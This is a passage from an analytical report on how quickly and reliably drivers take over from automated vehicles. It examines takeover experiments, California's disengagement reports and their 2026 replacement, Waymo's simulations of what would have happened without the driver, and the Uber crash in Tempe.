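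Supervising automation on the road can also take effort. The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* used the Detection Response Task, which measures how readily drivers respond to a simple signal, and found signs of higher workload under Level 2 automation. Short sessions may therefore miss drowsiness on some trips and the strain of continuous supervision on others.

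Sleep is a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues found a delay of about a second for drivers with closed eyes, but this is not a safe estimate for someone in deep sleep. A sleeping driver may not notice the request at all. If it wakes her, she may be confused for some time, so pressing a button or touching the wheel is weak evidence that she can drive.

Even if sleep is rare, it could account for most missed takeovers. Suppose that alert drivers miss 1 in 1,000 requests, sleeping drivers miss half, and 1 request in 100 comes while the driver is asleep. Drivers then miss about 6 requests in 1,000 overall, and five of those six misses involve a sleeping driver. An experiment with only alert participants would put the rate at 1 in 1,000. Correcting this estimate would require knowing how often drivers fall asleep with the automation on and how often the car detects it in time, and takeover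 experiments measure neither.

### Who takes part

The BMW and Volvo employees in the experiments may know more about driver assistance than most motorists. In Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten's sample, 83% regularly used adaptive cruise control. Familiarity could make them respond sooner because they understand a takeover request, or later because they trust the car. University experiments often rely on students instead, as in *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?*, where most participants were young college students.

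A direct test would put employees, students and other motorists through the same takeover. The closest available evidence is that age had no clear effect on takeover time. This makes students' average times less likely to be badly misleading, but they may still not represent people who are ill, drunk or unfamiliar with their car, few of whom take part in experiments.

Small samples are likely to miss rare failures, though they do not bias the average. If 1 driver in 100 would fail to respond, an experiment that tests 30 drivers once each has a 74% chance of recording no failures. Testing each driver more times helps less than the larger number of takeovers suggests, because the extra takeovers come from the same people.

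### How drivers change over months of use

Owners have time to learn where their car's automation fails, which should help them, but they also get used to it working, which might make them less attentive. Road data suggest that attention often declines, although the main studies did not measure whether emergency takeovers became slower.

*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* followed 29 people who drove Volvos with a Level 2 system for four weeks. In two of the three groups, drivers were more likely to be distracted or take both hands off the wheel in the last two weeks than in the first two. The third group did so often from the start. MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, ran the trial. In an earlier trial, described in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*,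 drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month.

Drivers can also learn to satisfy the car's safeguards without paying more attention. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that many Tesla drivers soon mastered the timing of the car's attention reminders. According to Malay Mail (2024), they responded to these reminders in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel. This response time comes from real roads, but it isn't a takeover time, because a driver can nudge the wheel without looking up from her phone.

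Klauer, Han and colleagues, in *Exploring Driver Adaptation to Lower Levels of Automation (L2)*, analysed 82 drivers during their first four weeks with a Level 2 car. As drivers went from under 3 hours of use to over 8, they did more high-risk tasks such as texting while the system was on, and fewer while it was available but off. Differences in road conditions are a less likely explanation because the system was available in both cases. If drivers had just got used to the cameras in the car, such tasks should have become more common whether the system was on or off.

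These new users drove 4.6 mph faster with the system on. A comparison group of 33 owners, who had driven their cars for several months to over a year, drove 2.7 mph faster. Higher speed reduces the time available in an emergency, so drivers' habits can make a late response more likely even if their response times stay the same. Klauer and colleagues did not establish whether these changes led to more crashes.

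More recent findings are broadly similar. In *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026) combined four sets of road data and found that drivers did other tasks more often, and for a greater share of the time, when Level 2 was on than when it was available but off. Drivers new to Level 2 took longer over tasks on the centre console or instrument panel than experienced drivers did, so experience did not make every measure worse.

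Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026), in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, interviewed 60 Australian drivers who had owned their current cars for an average of 2.3 years. Some described losing skills or paying less attention as they came to rely on assistance. But several examples concerned parking aids, and some participants had hardly used their cars' systems, so the interviews are better evidence that these effects can occur than of how common they are.

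How people adapt to Level 3 is less clear. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten cite a simulator study by Metz and colleagues in which participants came to trust the system more and watch the road less over six sessions. In a later road test of prototype Level 3 cars, summarised by Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, Metz and colleagues found that drivers understood the system better and felt safer with repeated use, but did not trust it more overall. It is therefore too early to assume that every owner becomes steadily more complacent.

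### Which kind of validity the evidence supports

The evidence does not support absolute validity. Drivers in the Tesla were about a third faster than drivers in the simulator, and Liang and colleagues warn that times from real cars can differ substantially from simulator times. Shortening every simulator time by a third would be a mistake, because the comparison involved no emergency, used different controls, and left out rare failures, drowsiness and months of use, most of which should make real responses slower.

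Relative validity has moderate support, more from gaze data than from the correlation of 0.97. In the simulator experiment that Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten cite, the share of time drivers looked at the road fell from 74.5% in manual driving to 54% with automation. On the road in Gothenburg, it fell from 75% to 41%, a drop about two-thirds larger. Drivers' attention also recovered at a similar pace in both settings. In the Leeds simulator, drivers who had been looking away when the automation cut out were watching the road again after 15 to 20 seconds.

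For takeover times in emergencies, even relative validity is uncertain. In the prediction model from 2021, high urgency shortened takeover times in less realistic simulators but lengthened them in the most realistic ones. The paper describes this result as implausible and probably influenced by other factors. If it were real, though, even the direction of an important effect could be wrong in simulator studies.

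An experiment is most likely to give the right ranking when the reason for a difference is the same on the road. A driver has to put down her phone before she can grip the wheel, whether in a simulator or on a motorway, so it is reasonable to expect a handheld device to delay her in both. Rankings that depend on trust, fear or boredom are less reliable, because a short, safe experiment is least able to reproduce these. Even a reliable ranking doesn't show how many drivers will miss a deadline.

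## What California required testers to report about disengagements

The takeovers in California's disengagement reports happened in real traffic and nobody staged them, so the reports should avoid some of the problems of experiments. But the people taking over were trained test drivers, and their employers decided which takeovers to report.

### From the car to the published table

In an invented case, a test car is driving itself along a street in San Francisco on 10 March 2025 when someone opens the door of a parked van ahead. The car doesn't change course, so the test driver steers round the door, and this steering switches off the autonomous mode.

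A test driver's employer first had to decide whether an event was a disengagement. Under the rule that applied at the time, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, an event counted if a failure of the technology was detected or if safe operation required the test driver to switch off autonomous mode and take "immediate manual control".

The car detected no failure here, so the takeover counts only if safety required it, which is hard to know, as with other precautionary takeovers. The rule did not say who should decide. In practice the company did, because it kept the data and wrote the report.

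After a disengagement, a company could simulate what the car would have done next to try to determine whether it had to report the event. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) seems to have been wary of this. Its *Express Terms*, the proposed wording of the 2026 rules, includes an abandoned draft that would have required companies to report disengagements "irrespective of the results of simulations" that predict crashes.

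Suppose the company decides that the takeover counts. It then records:

- whether the car is capable of operating without a driver, and whether it had one at the time
- the type of road, in this case a street
- who initiated the disengagement (the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger)
- what caused it, in language that a non-technical person can understand

The company also lists how many miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month. Its report for the year to 30 November 2025 was due by 1 January 2026. The DMV released the reports on 20 February 2026, more than 11 months after someone opened the van door.

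The rule did not require testers to report the car's speed, how close it came to the door, how long the driver took to respond, or what would have happened if she had not intervened.

For estimating human error, the most important omission from disengagement reports is cases in which the driver should have taken over but didn't. If the driver had been looking elsewhere and the car had hit the door in autonomous mode, the company would have had no takeover to report and would have had to file a collision report instead.

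### The response time that California stopped asking for

The first version of the rule dates from 2014, and Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* reprinted it in full. The 2014 version defined a disengagement in the same words as the later one, except that the later one added a clause for driverless vehicles. But the 2014 version also required companies to report how long the test driver took to assume manual control after she "was alerted of the technology failure".

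This is close to a takeover time, and researchers have analysed the figures that companies supplied. However, the requirement gave no starting point for timing cases like the van door, where the car gave no alert, and it did not define manual control. It was also unclear whether companies had to report a time for each disengagement or could give an average, because they had to summarise their disengagements by month.

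Under the later version, testers no longer had to report the response time, but they now had to report who initiated the disengagement. The 2026 column in this table shows the rule that has since replaced both versions.

| | 2014 rule | Later rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which takeovers count | Those after a detected failure or required for safe operation | The same | Those in response to a system failure |
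| Time from alert to manual control | Yes | No | No |
| Who initiated it | No | Yes | No |
| Whether it was part of a planned test | Yes | No | No |
| Location | Type of road | Type of road | Coordinates |
| How often companies report | Yearly | Yearly | Monthly |

The change most likely took effect on 2 April 2018. According to the California State Assembly, California first allowed test vehicles without a driver on that date. The later version covers these vehicles, so it can't be older in its present form, and the DMV would have had to rewrite the section then to include them. A later date is possible, because the version in the state code refers to a reporting form revised in July 2020. If April 2018 is right, the report for the year to November 2017 was the last to fall entirely under the old requirement.

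The reports became much less useful for studying drivers when California stopped requiring response times, but knowing who initiated a disengagement helps too. If the technology initiated it, the situation was probably similar to a takeover request. If the test driver did, she either noticed a silent failure or took over as a precaution. An analyst would want both the initiator and the response time for each disengagement, but neither version of the rule required both.

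### How much driving the last report covered

Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on California's public roads between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026), which announced the last report. The California State Assembly puts the driverless part at 4.192 million miles, which leaves about 4.8 million with a test driver on board. CollisionWeek's *California Reported Total Autonomous Test Vehicle Mileage Down by Half* (2025) gives the previous year's figures.

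| Test miles | Year to November 2024 | Year to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| With a test driver | 3,945,171 | About 4.8 million |
| Driverless | 552,895 | 4.192 million |
| Total | 4,498,066 | More than 9 million |

Total miles doubled to 9 million, but about four-fifths of the increase came from driverless miles. Miles with a test driver rose by only about a fifth. The takeover rate should be based on the 4.8 million miles with a test driver, because dividing by all 9 million would make takeovers look about half as frequent as they were.

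Total test mileage can also fall sharply. CollisionWeek reports that companies drove 4.5 million miles in the year to November 2024, less than half the previous year's figure. A drop in disengagements from one year to the next may therefore just mean that companies did less testing.

The California DMV's announcement gives neither the total number of disengagements nor the share that test drivers initiated. It says the reports are not designed for comparing companies. The warning is sensible because one company may test on quiet suburban roads and another in the centre of San Francisco, and each decides for itself what safe operation requires.

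The reports also left out a lot of driving:

- **Private roads and simulation.** A company could find its worst faults on a closed track, and they would never appear in the reports.
- **Other states.** A company that tried new software in Arizona first would look better in California than one that did all of its testing there.
- **Systems below Level 3.** This excluded ordinary motorists supervising Level 2 cars.
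- **Deployed fleets.** Once a company had permission to operate commercially, it did not have to report disengagements on those trips.

California did not require companies to report disengagements from deployed fleets, and this exclusion removed more miles from the data than any other. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly, although some of these may have been test miles. The exclusion matters less for a study of human backups, because Waymo's deployed cars have nobody in the driver's seat to take over.

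*CA AB3061*, a bill from the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session, would have required companies to report disengagements from July 2025 whether they were testing or deploying their vehicles. The bill evidently did not change the rule, because in February 2026 the DMV still described deployed fleets as exempt.

### What replaced the reports

On 28 April 2026, the California DMV announced new rules that ended disengagement reporting, introduced three reports on how vehicles behave, and expanded the reporting of collisions and mileage (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

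The closest replacement is the report on system failures. A company testing with a driver must report each time the driver takes over in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". This is a malfunction, in the automation or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the automation from reliably doing its part of the driving. The company gives the date, time, coordinates and cause. It describes the cause in plain language and assigns it to a category, such as a software issue, the weather or the actions of other road users.

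Companies testing without a driver report vehicle immobilisations, which are stops in an active traffic lane after which the vehicle can't continue and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. The California State Assembly notes that the DMV had previously learned of such stops only from social media and the news. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Many of these stops might not count under the new definition, because the cars eventually completed their trips.

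The report on hard braking covers test vehicles with or without a driver. A braking event counts if the automation braked at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slowed the vehicle by at least 3 m/s, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. For example, braking at 6 m/s² for half a second would just qualify on such a road, but not on a 25 mph residential street.

None of these reports records how long a human took to respond to a request or a hazard. For immobilisations, companies must report how many minutes passed before a person drove the vehicle away. That could include the time it took someone to travel to the scene, so it gives little information about how quickly a driver can take over.

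The hard-braking report is more detailed, but it covers the automation rather than the test driver. Companies must report the distance to the object that triggered the braking and how fast the vehicle was approaching it. An analyst can use these figures to calculate the time to collision when the automation braked, but not when a test driver took over.

The department may ask a company for more information about a particular system failure, including camera footage and up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before the event. This could show how a hazard developed, but companies don't have to provide it routinely, and data that stop at the event may not include the driver's response.

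California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets 26 August 2026 as the start of monthly reporting, 120 days after the new rules took effect. Only collision reporting began immediately. The last disengagement report covered the period through November 2025, so neither series appears to include almost nine months of takeovers by test drivers.

Makers of deployed Level 3 cars must now report takeovers by fallback-ready users that happened because of a system failure, which is useful for studying human backups. The first quarterly report is due by 30 September 2026. The old reports did not cover these drivers. However, a maker has to report only the takeovers it learns about, and for privately owned cars it can leave out when and where they happened. There will probably be few reports, since the California State Assembly counted only one company with a Level 3 deployment permit.

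### Whether California should have kept the reports

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful measure of safety. The department accepted industry commenters' argument that test drivers often disengage for routine or discretionary reasons, even when the automation has not failed. It expects the new reports to show real failures without the "operational decisions or conservative safety practices" that earlier reports included.

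The text of the old rule required companies to report only detected failures and takeovers needed for safe operation. Part of this argument relies on the department's broader description of the rule, which says companies had to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including precautionary and routine ones.

| What the test driver does | Old rule | "Any deactivation" | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
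| Takes over when the software crashes and the car alerts her | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Brakes because the car has not slowed for a pedestrian | Counts | Counts | Counts if the company finds a system failure |
| Steers away early from a lorry drifting towards her lane | Counts if safe operation required it | Counts | Does not count without a system failure |
| Switches to manual driving to park for lunch | Does not count | Counts | Does not count |

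The department's description fits its abandoned draft better. The draft would have expanded disengagement reporting to include any time a test driver "determines it to be appropriate" to switch off the autonomous mode, except in planned tests or when the vehicle reaches the edge of the area where the system can drive. The industry opposed the expansion, and the department dropped both it and the existing reports.

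The department misdescribed the rule, but it could still be right about the data. If companies reported lunch breaks as a precaution, the reports would have been full of routine events whatever the law required. But that would be a reason to enforce the definition or ask for clearer categories of cause. The abandoned draft included such categories, including errors in perceiving the surroundings and in predicting what other road users would do.

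The pedestrian example in the table is the strongest argument for keeping the reports. Suppose the car's sensors and computers worked as designed, but the software misjudged where the pedestrian was going. The test driver prevented a collision, so the old rule clearly applied. Under the new rule, the company has to decide whether a misjudgement is a malfunction. If it decides it isn't, the reports will omit one of the most informative kinds of takeover, in which the driver notices a problem without a warning.

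Even when the company reports the takeover, it no longer has to state who initiated it. An analyst may still be able to guess from the description of the cause whether the car alerted the driver.

There is also a reasonable case for the change. Precautionary takeovers are hard to interpret, and a company that fears bad publicity from a high count might discourage its test drivers from stepping in early, which would make testing more dangerous. The new definition reduces that incentive because a precautionary takeover counts only if the system has failed. The new reports should also contain fewer events in which nobody needed to act.

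This benefit depends on companies applying the definition of "system failure" honestly, and they have a reason to interpret it narrowly. A company applying to extend its driverless testing to new areas or much higher speeds must submit its system failures from the previous year.

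## What the reports show about test drivers' responses

Several research teams analysed the response times that companies reported before California dropped the requirement. The average was under a second, less than a third of the 2.72 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis of experiments.

### Averages of under a second

Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles: Disengagements, Accidents and Reaction Times*, analysed the first reports, which covered September 2014 to November 2015. Only Mercedes-Benz and Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, gave exact response times. Other companies gave upper limits such as "<1 sec", which the researchers left out.

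| Disengagements | Number | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, system failures | 165 | 0.83 s | 0.53 s |
| Mercedes-Benz, system failures | 487 | 0.84 s | 0.90 s |
| Both, other road users | 11 | 0.93 s | 0.48 s |
| Both, bad weather | 10 | 0.82 s | 0.58 s |
| Both, construction zones | 5 | 0.67 s | 0.54 s |

The two companies' means are almost identical, but Mercedes-Benz's standard deviation is larger than its mean. A response time can't be negative, so some of its drivers must have taken far longer than average. After system failures on city streets, the most common response time was 0.37 seconds, less than half the mean of 0.83 seconds, so most drivers were probably quicker than the mean and a slow minority pulled it up.

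Nearly all of these times (652 of 678) followed system failures, in which the car detects a problem and alerts the driver, so they provide very little evidence about silent failures.

Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, added another year of reports and found a mean response time of 0.85 seconds, with a long tail of slow responses. The tail included a Volkswagen entry of nearly four hours, which they suspected was an error but could not confirm. The mean can't include this entry, which alone would add about 2.7 seconds to the average across all 5,328 disengagements in the data.

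Excluding a reported reaction time of four hours is easy to justify, but a cutoff is hard to choose. A 20-second entry could be a clerical error, or it could reflect a driver who wasn't paying attention, which is the case a safety analyst most needs to know about.

*Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (Dinges and Durisek, SAE International, 2019) compares the times reported from 2015 to 2017 with research on how quickly people brake in cars and on motorcycles. Dixit and colleagues made a similar comparison. They cite a study by Fambro and colleagues in which drivers of test vehicles took 0.82 seconds to brake, and call the match with the reported times remarkable. The match may be partly a coincidence, because California never defined "manual control". A company could have stopped timing when the driver took hold of the wheel, whereas a driver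 who brakes has to press a pedal.

In Fambro's study, people took about 0.27 seconds longer to brake in their own cars, so Banerjee and colleagues put an ordinary driver's response time at 1.09 seconds. They conclude that the driver of an automated car has to be as alert as any other driver. That may be true, but the response times can't establish it, because they don't show how quickly the test drivers needed to respond. That depends on the drivers' time budgets, which companies did not have to report.

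### Why the times are so short

Test drivers were unusually well prepared. According to Dixit and colleagues, Google's drivers had formal training that included a rain simulator and a traffic circle, and were told to take control as often as they felt necessary. According to the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's drivers had to keep their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake. In experiments, participants typically need about 1.5 seconds to get their hands to the wheel, and a test driver who follows instructions like Uber's saves nearly all of that time.

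Timing also started at the alert, so the response time excluded the time the car took to detect the problem. If the car detected a sensor failure after 2 seconds and the driver took over 0.8 seconds later, the company would report 0.8 seconds. This makes the California times look short compared with those for silent failures. It doesn't explain why test drivers were faster than participants who got a takeover request, because experimenters also start timing at the request.

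When a report gave a time as a range, Banerjee and colleagues used the upper limit, so "<1 sec" became 1 second. This would make the average longer, if anything. The bigger concern is that a company could write "<1 sec" for every disengagement without measuring each one carefully, which would hide any slow responses.

The averages also leave out cases in which the test driver never responded, because the company had no disengagement to report. In an experiment, the researcher would know that a response time was missing.

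Banerjee and colleagues warn that test drivers are trained and paid to pay attention, and that their results may not apply to ordinary users.

### Slower responses as the miles add up

In both analyses, response times rose as a company's cars covered more miles. Banerjee and colleagues report correlations of 0.19 for Waymo and 0.11 for Mercedes-Benz, which they take as a sign that drivers become less alert as the automation improves. Dixit and colleagues found similar correlations but attribute the rise to growing trust.

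The correlations are statistically significant but very weak. A correlation of 0.19 means mileage accounts for about 4% of the variation in response times, and a correlation of 0.11 means it accounts for about 1%. In Dixit and colleagues' data for Google, where the correlation was 0.16, responses were about 0.09 seconds slower for each standard deviation increase in mileage. A car at 45 mph travels less than 2 metres in that time.

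It is also unclear what the mileage measures. Both teams used the company's total, so a driver hired last week counts as having the whole fleet's experience. The total can only rise, so other changes over the same months, such as new routes or software that gives earlier alerts, could produce the correlation. Test drivers can become complacent, but these figures are poor evidence of how complacent they become.

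### One accident per 127 disengagements

Banerjee and colleagues count 42 accidents and 5,328 disengagements, or one accident for every 127 disengagements. They describe the 42 as disengagements that "led to accidents". This ratio does not by itself show that test drivers fail in 1 of 127 takeovers, which would be a human error probability of 0.8%.

But most of these accidents were probably not failures by the test driver. Dixit and colleagues list the 12 accidents up to February 2016. In 7 of them, another vehicle hit a stationary test car, and the test car was at fault in only one. A driver waiting at a red light can rarely avoid being hit from behind by taking control. Uber's records, which NTSB examined, show the same pattern. Excluding the fatal crash in Tempe, there were 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. Another vehicle hit the test car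 in 33 of them, and a pedestrian vandalised it in two.

Many of the accidents did not follow a disengagement either. Banerjee and colleagues' first year of data contains ten accidents, which match the first ten in Dixit and colleagues' list. In two, the driver had switched to manual control moments earlier. The other eight happened with the car still in autonomous mode, so a disengagement can't have led to them. Khattak, Fontaine and Smith, in *Exploratory investigation of disengagements and crashes in autonomous vehicles under mixed traffic*, avoid this mistake by treating crashes with and without a disengagement as separate outcomes.

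A driver may have responded in time even when a crash follows a disengagement. In one case that Banerjee and colleagues describe, a Waymo car decided to yield to a pedestrian but did not stop, so the driver took over as a precaution. A vehicle behind, which was changing lanes, then hit the car. The event counts among the 42 crashes even though the driver did her job.

The number of disengagements is just as hard to interpret, because it depends heavily on the company. The totals below come from Banerjee and colleagues' data.

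| Company | Disengagements | Accidents | Disengagements per accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 464 | 25 | 18.6 |
| GM Cruise | 284 | 14 | 20.3 |
| Nissan | 135 | 1 | 135 |
| Delphi | 572 | 1 | 572 |
| Bosch | 2,067 | None reported | |
| Mercedes-Benz | 1,360 | None reported | |
| Volkswagen, Tesla, Ford and BMW | 446 | None reported | |
| Uber | None reported | 1 | |

The ratio can get worse when a company improves its software, because the cars then need fewer takeovers, so it doesn't measure driver error. Waymo's ratio is about 30 times worse than Delphi's because its cars needed so few takeovers, even though they drove about 42,000 miles per accident, compared with about 20,000 for Delphi's.

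Bosch drove fewer than 2,000 miles but accounts for 39% of the disengagements, all of which it described as planned tests. Excluding Bosch, there was one accident per 78 disengagements.

Later reports change the ratio even more. Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020), in *Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements*, count 124 crashes and 159,840 disengagements since the testing programme began, or one crash per 1,289 disengagements. This is about ten times the earlier number of disengagements per crash, but test drivers can hardly have improved that much in a few years. The distance per crash barely changed, from about 26,600 miles in the earlier data to 29,600, while disengagements went from one every 210 miles to one every 23. Nearly all of the apparent improvement therefore comes from companies reporting more disengagements.

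A real human error probability would be:

HEP = *M* / (*S* + *M*)

Here *S* is the number of necessary takeovers that succeeded, and *M* is the number that failed or never happened. The disengagement count includes *S* and unnecessary takeovers. The accident count includes only the cases in *M* that ended in a crash, plus crashes that no test driver could have prevented.

Suppose a company reports 1,000 disengagements and 8 accidents, a ratio of 0.8%. If 40 of the takeovers were necessary and succeeded, and drivers missed 2 other necessary takeovers, the human error probability is 2/42, or 4.8%. If 400 had been necessary and succeeded instead of 40, the probability would be 2/402, or 0.5%, but the published ratio would still be 0.8%.

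### Who initiates a disengagement

An analyst could start estimating *S* by separating takeovers that the car requested from those that the driver decided on. Boggs and colleagues found that the human was more likely than the automation to initiate a disengagement. When the automation initiated one, the cause was more often a fault in the hardware, software or path planning.

California's response times were measured from an alert, so the averages of 0.83 and 0.85 seconds are of little use for understanding takeovers without one, which may be the most common kind.

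Companies reported very different shares of driver-initiated disengagements. In Banerjee and colleagues' data, Waymo, Mercedes-Benz and Nissan each attributed roughly half to the driver, Tesla less than 2% and Volkswagen none. Bosch and GM Cruise called all of theirs planned tests, but Banerjee and colleagues understood this to mean that only the tests were planned and the disengagements happened naturally.

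Researchers' counts sometimes differ even for the same company. Banerjee and colleagues' percentages imply about 230 driver-initiated disengagements at Waymo over two years. Dixit and colleagues count 69 in the first year, and Waymo reported only 123 disengagements of any kind in the second, so the two-year total could be at most 192. The two teams must have classified some disengagements differently.

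Boggs and colleagues also found that the automation's share rose slightly as a company's testing matured. That would be encouraging if the cars were getting better at detecting their own faults. But it would also happen if drivers came to trust the car and took over less often as a precaution. (Their summary contradicts itself about whether the automation initiates more disengagements on streets or on motorways, so it is no help on that question.)

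Dixit and colleagues found that months with more automatic disengagements per mile also had more manual ones, with a correlation of 0.73. They suggest that drivers who see the automation fail lose trust in it and become quicker to step in. Other explanations are at least as likely. A difficult route would increase both kinds of disengagement. The analysis also combined data from Google, which had about 1 disengagement per 1,000 miles, and Mercedes-Benz, which had about 980. A gap that large could produce much of the correlation by itself.

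Knowing who initiated a takeover does not establish whether it was necessary.

### What the car would have done without the driver

Waymo tried to answer this question by simulating what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes the method and applies it to 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with a test driver on board.

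The simulation starts with the car's position, speed and sensor data at the moment of the disengagement. Waymo runs the software version the car was using and calculates the path the car would have taken over the next few seconds. It then checks whether that path crosses the recorded path of anyone else.

If the car's simulated path crosses another vehicle's recorded path, there would not necessarily have been a collision. In an example from the paper, the car begins to slow for a pedestrian on the pavement. The test driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up. In the simulation, the car continues to slow, and the vehicle behind drives through it because it had no reason to brake in reality. Waymo therefore replaces the other vehicle's recorded path with a model of how a human would respond, including a delay before braking or swerving. If the vehicles still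 collide, Waymo estimates how severe the collision would have been.

More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact in the simulation. The other 27 did, which implies at least 27,000 disengagements in total. Waymo counted every switch out of autonomous mode, a much broader definition than California's. In four of the simulated collisions, another vehicle was trying to pass on the right as the Waymo car prepared to turn right. The test driver took over each time, but in the simulation the car turned into the other vehicle. Five simulated collisions would have been severe enough to set off an airbag.

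Such a simulation is far more informative than a count of takeovers, because it identifies those that probably prevented a collision. Google had done something similar for its first report to California. According to Dixit and colleagues, it found that 13 (19%) of its 69 driver-initiated disengagements would have ended in a collision without the takeover. That is much more than 0.1%, but Google had already limited the 69 to takeovers that safe operation required. It considered the other 56 safety-critical too, for instance because the car had to perceive a traffic light properly or give way to a cyclist. A takeover can therefore be necessary even if the simulation shows no contact.

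The results depend on how well Waymo can predict other people's behavior. For simplicity, its model gives a single response to each situation, although a real driver might respond differently if, for example, she was looking at her phone. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated collisions might not have happened in reality, and that some events simulated as harmless might have ended in a collision. The model is also proprietary, which makes it hard for outsiders to check.

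The simulation still doesn't provide a human error probability. There were 20 real contacts, 19 of them with a test driver on board. The drivers' failure rate could be anywhere from zero, if nobody could have prevented any of those 19, to 41% (19 of 46 occasions), if a good driver could have prevented them all. It is probably much closer to zero, because in at least 13 of the 19 another vehicle ran into the back of Waymo's. To measure the rate, Waymo would have to run the opposite simulation, in which the driver takes over in cases where she actually did nothing. It would also need to include near misses, because a driver can miss a necessary takeover without a collision.

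Schwall and colleagues warn against generalizing from their drivers' performance to other people's. Waymo selects people with good driving records, teaches them about fatigue, has strict rules on phones and monitors them for drowsiness. While the automation is on, the drivers' only task is to watch the road and the car.

### The takeover that came too late in Tempe

In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The test driver also only had to watch the road and the car. The times in this table come from the NTSB's final report and differ slightly from the figures that Mutzenich and colleagues give.

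| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 s | The test driver looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 s | The car detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 s | The software recognises an emergency but holds back braking for a second, without an alert |
| About 1 s | The test driver looks up |
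| 0.2 s | An alert sounds |
| 0.02 s | The test driver steers, which switches off the automation |

The software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared false alarms, and it relied on the driver to handle emergencies during that second. The driver first braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

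NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact. This was therefore a missed takeover in the sense that matters for a human error probability. But the driver did switch off the automation before the collision, 0.18 seconds after the alert. On California's old definition, that is her response time, and it is less than a quarter of the 0.83-second average. (The crash happened in Arizona, so California's rules did not apply.)

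The test driver was most likely responding to the pedestrian, whom she had had about a second to see, rather than to the alert. If she had looked up slightly later, she would not have taken over before the impact. A count of disengagements would include her takeover but would leave out the case where she looked up too late. Either way, a reader could not tell from the count that the backup had failed.

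About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the car had alerted her that the automation was switching off, and she took control 3 seconds later without incident. An analyst who saw only the two response times would think she had done much better the second time.

The video from inside the car, however, shows that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her phone records show that she was streaming a television programme. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the same stretch of road as the crash, one lap earlier. No emergency arose during that look, so she missed no takeover, and a disengagement report would not have mentioned it.

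Uber's personnel records contained no warning signs either. The driver had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. She had never been reprimanded and had earned a performance award a few months earlier. Uber could have checked video from its cars to see whether drivers were watching the road, but the NTSB found that it rarely did.

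## From takeover times to a probability of failure

Experimenters decide when a driver has to act and can count the drivers who fail, so they could calculate a human error probability directly, which nobody can do from California's reports. Most experimenters publish a mean takeover time instead. Estimating a probability of failure from that mean requires several assumptions, and a poor one can make the estimate wrong by a factor of a thousand.

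### Late responses and wrong ones

A takeover can fail because the driver acts too late, or because she acts in time and does the wrong thing, such as swerving into a car in the next lane. McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, in *Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs*, divide the problem the same way. In their review, safety depends mainly on the time budget and on how effective the driver's action is. If *T* is the takeover time and *B* the time budget, then

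P(failure) = P(*T* > *B*) + P(*T* ≤ *B*) × P(wrong response, given *T* ≤ *B*)

If 2% of drivers are late and 3% of the others do something dangerous, the probability of failure is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03, or about 5%.

Takeover times help estimate only the first term, and the second can be much larger. In the Mineta study, most drivers steered quickly, but 25 of the 36 left their lane. If leaving the lane counts as a failure, 69% of them failed, and their steering times alone would have given little sign of it. The share of wrong responses also depends on the time budget, because drivers with less notice respond sooner and less carefully, so a share measured with 10 seconds' notice is probably too low for 5 seconds' notice.

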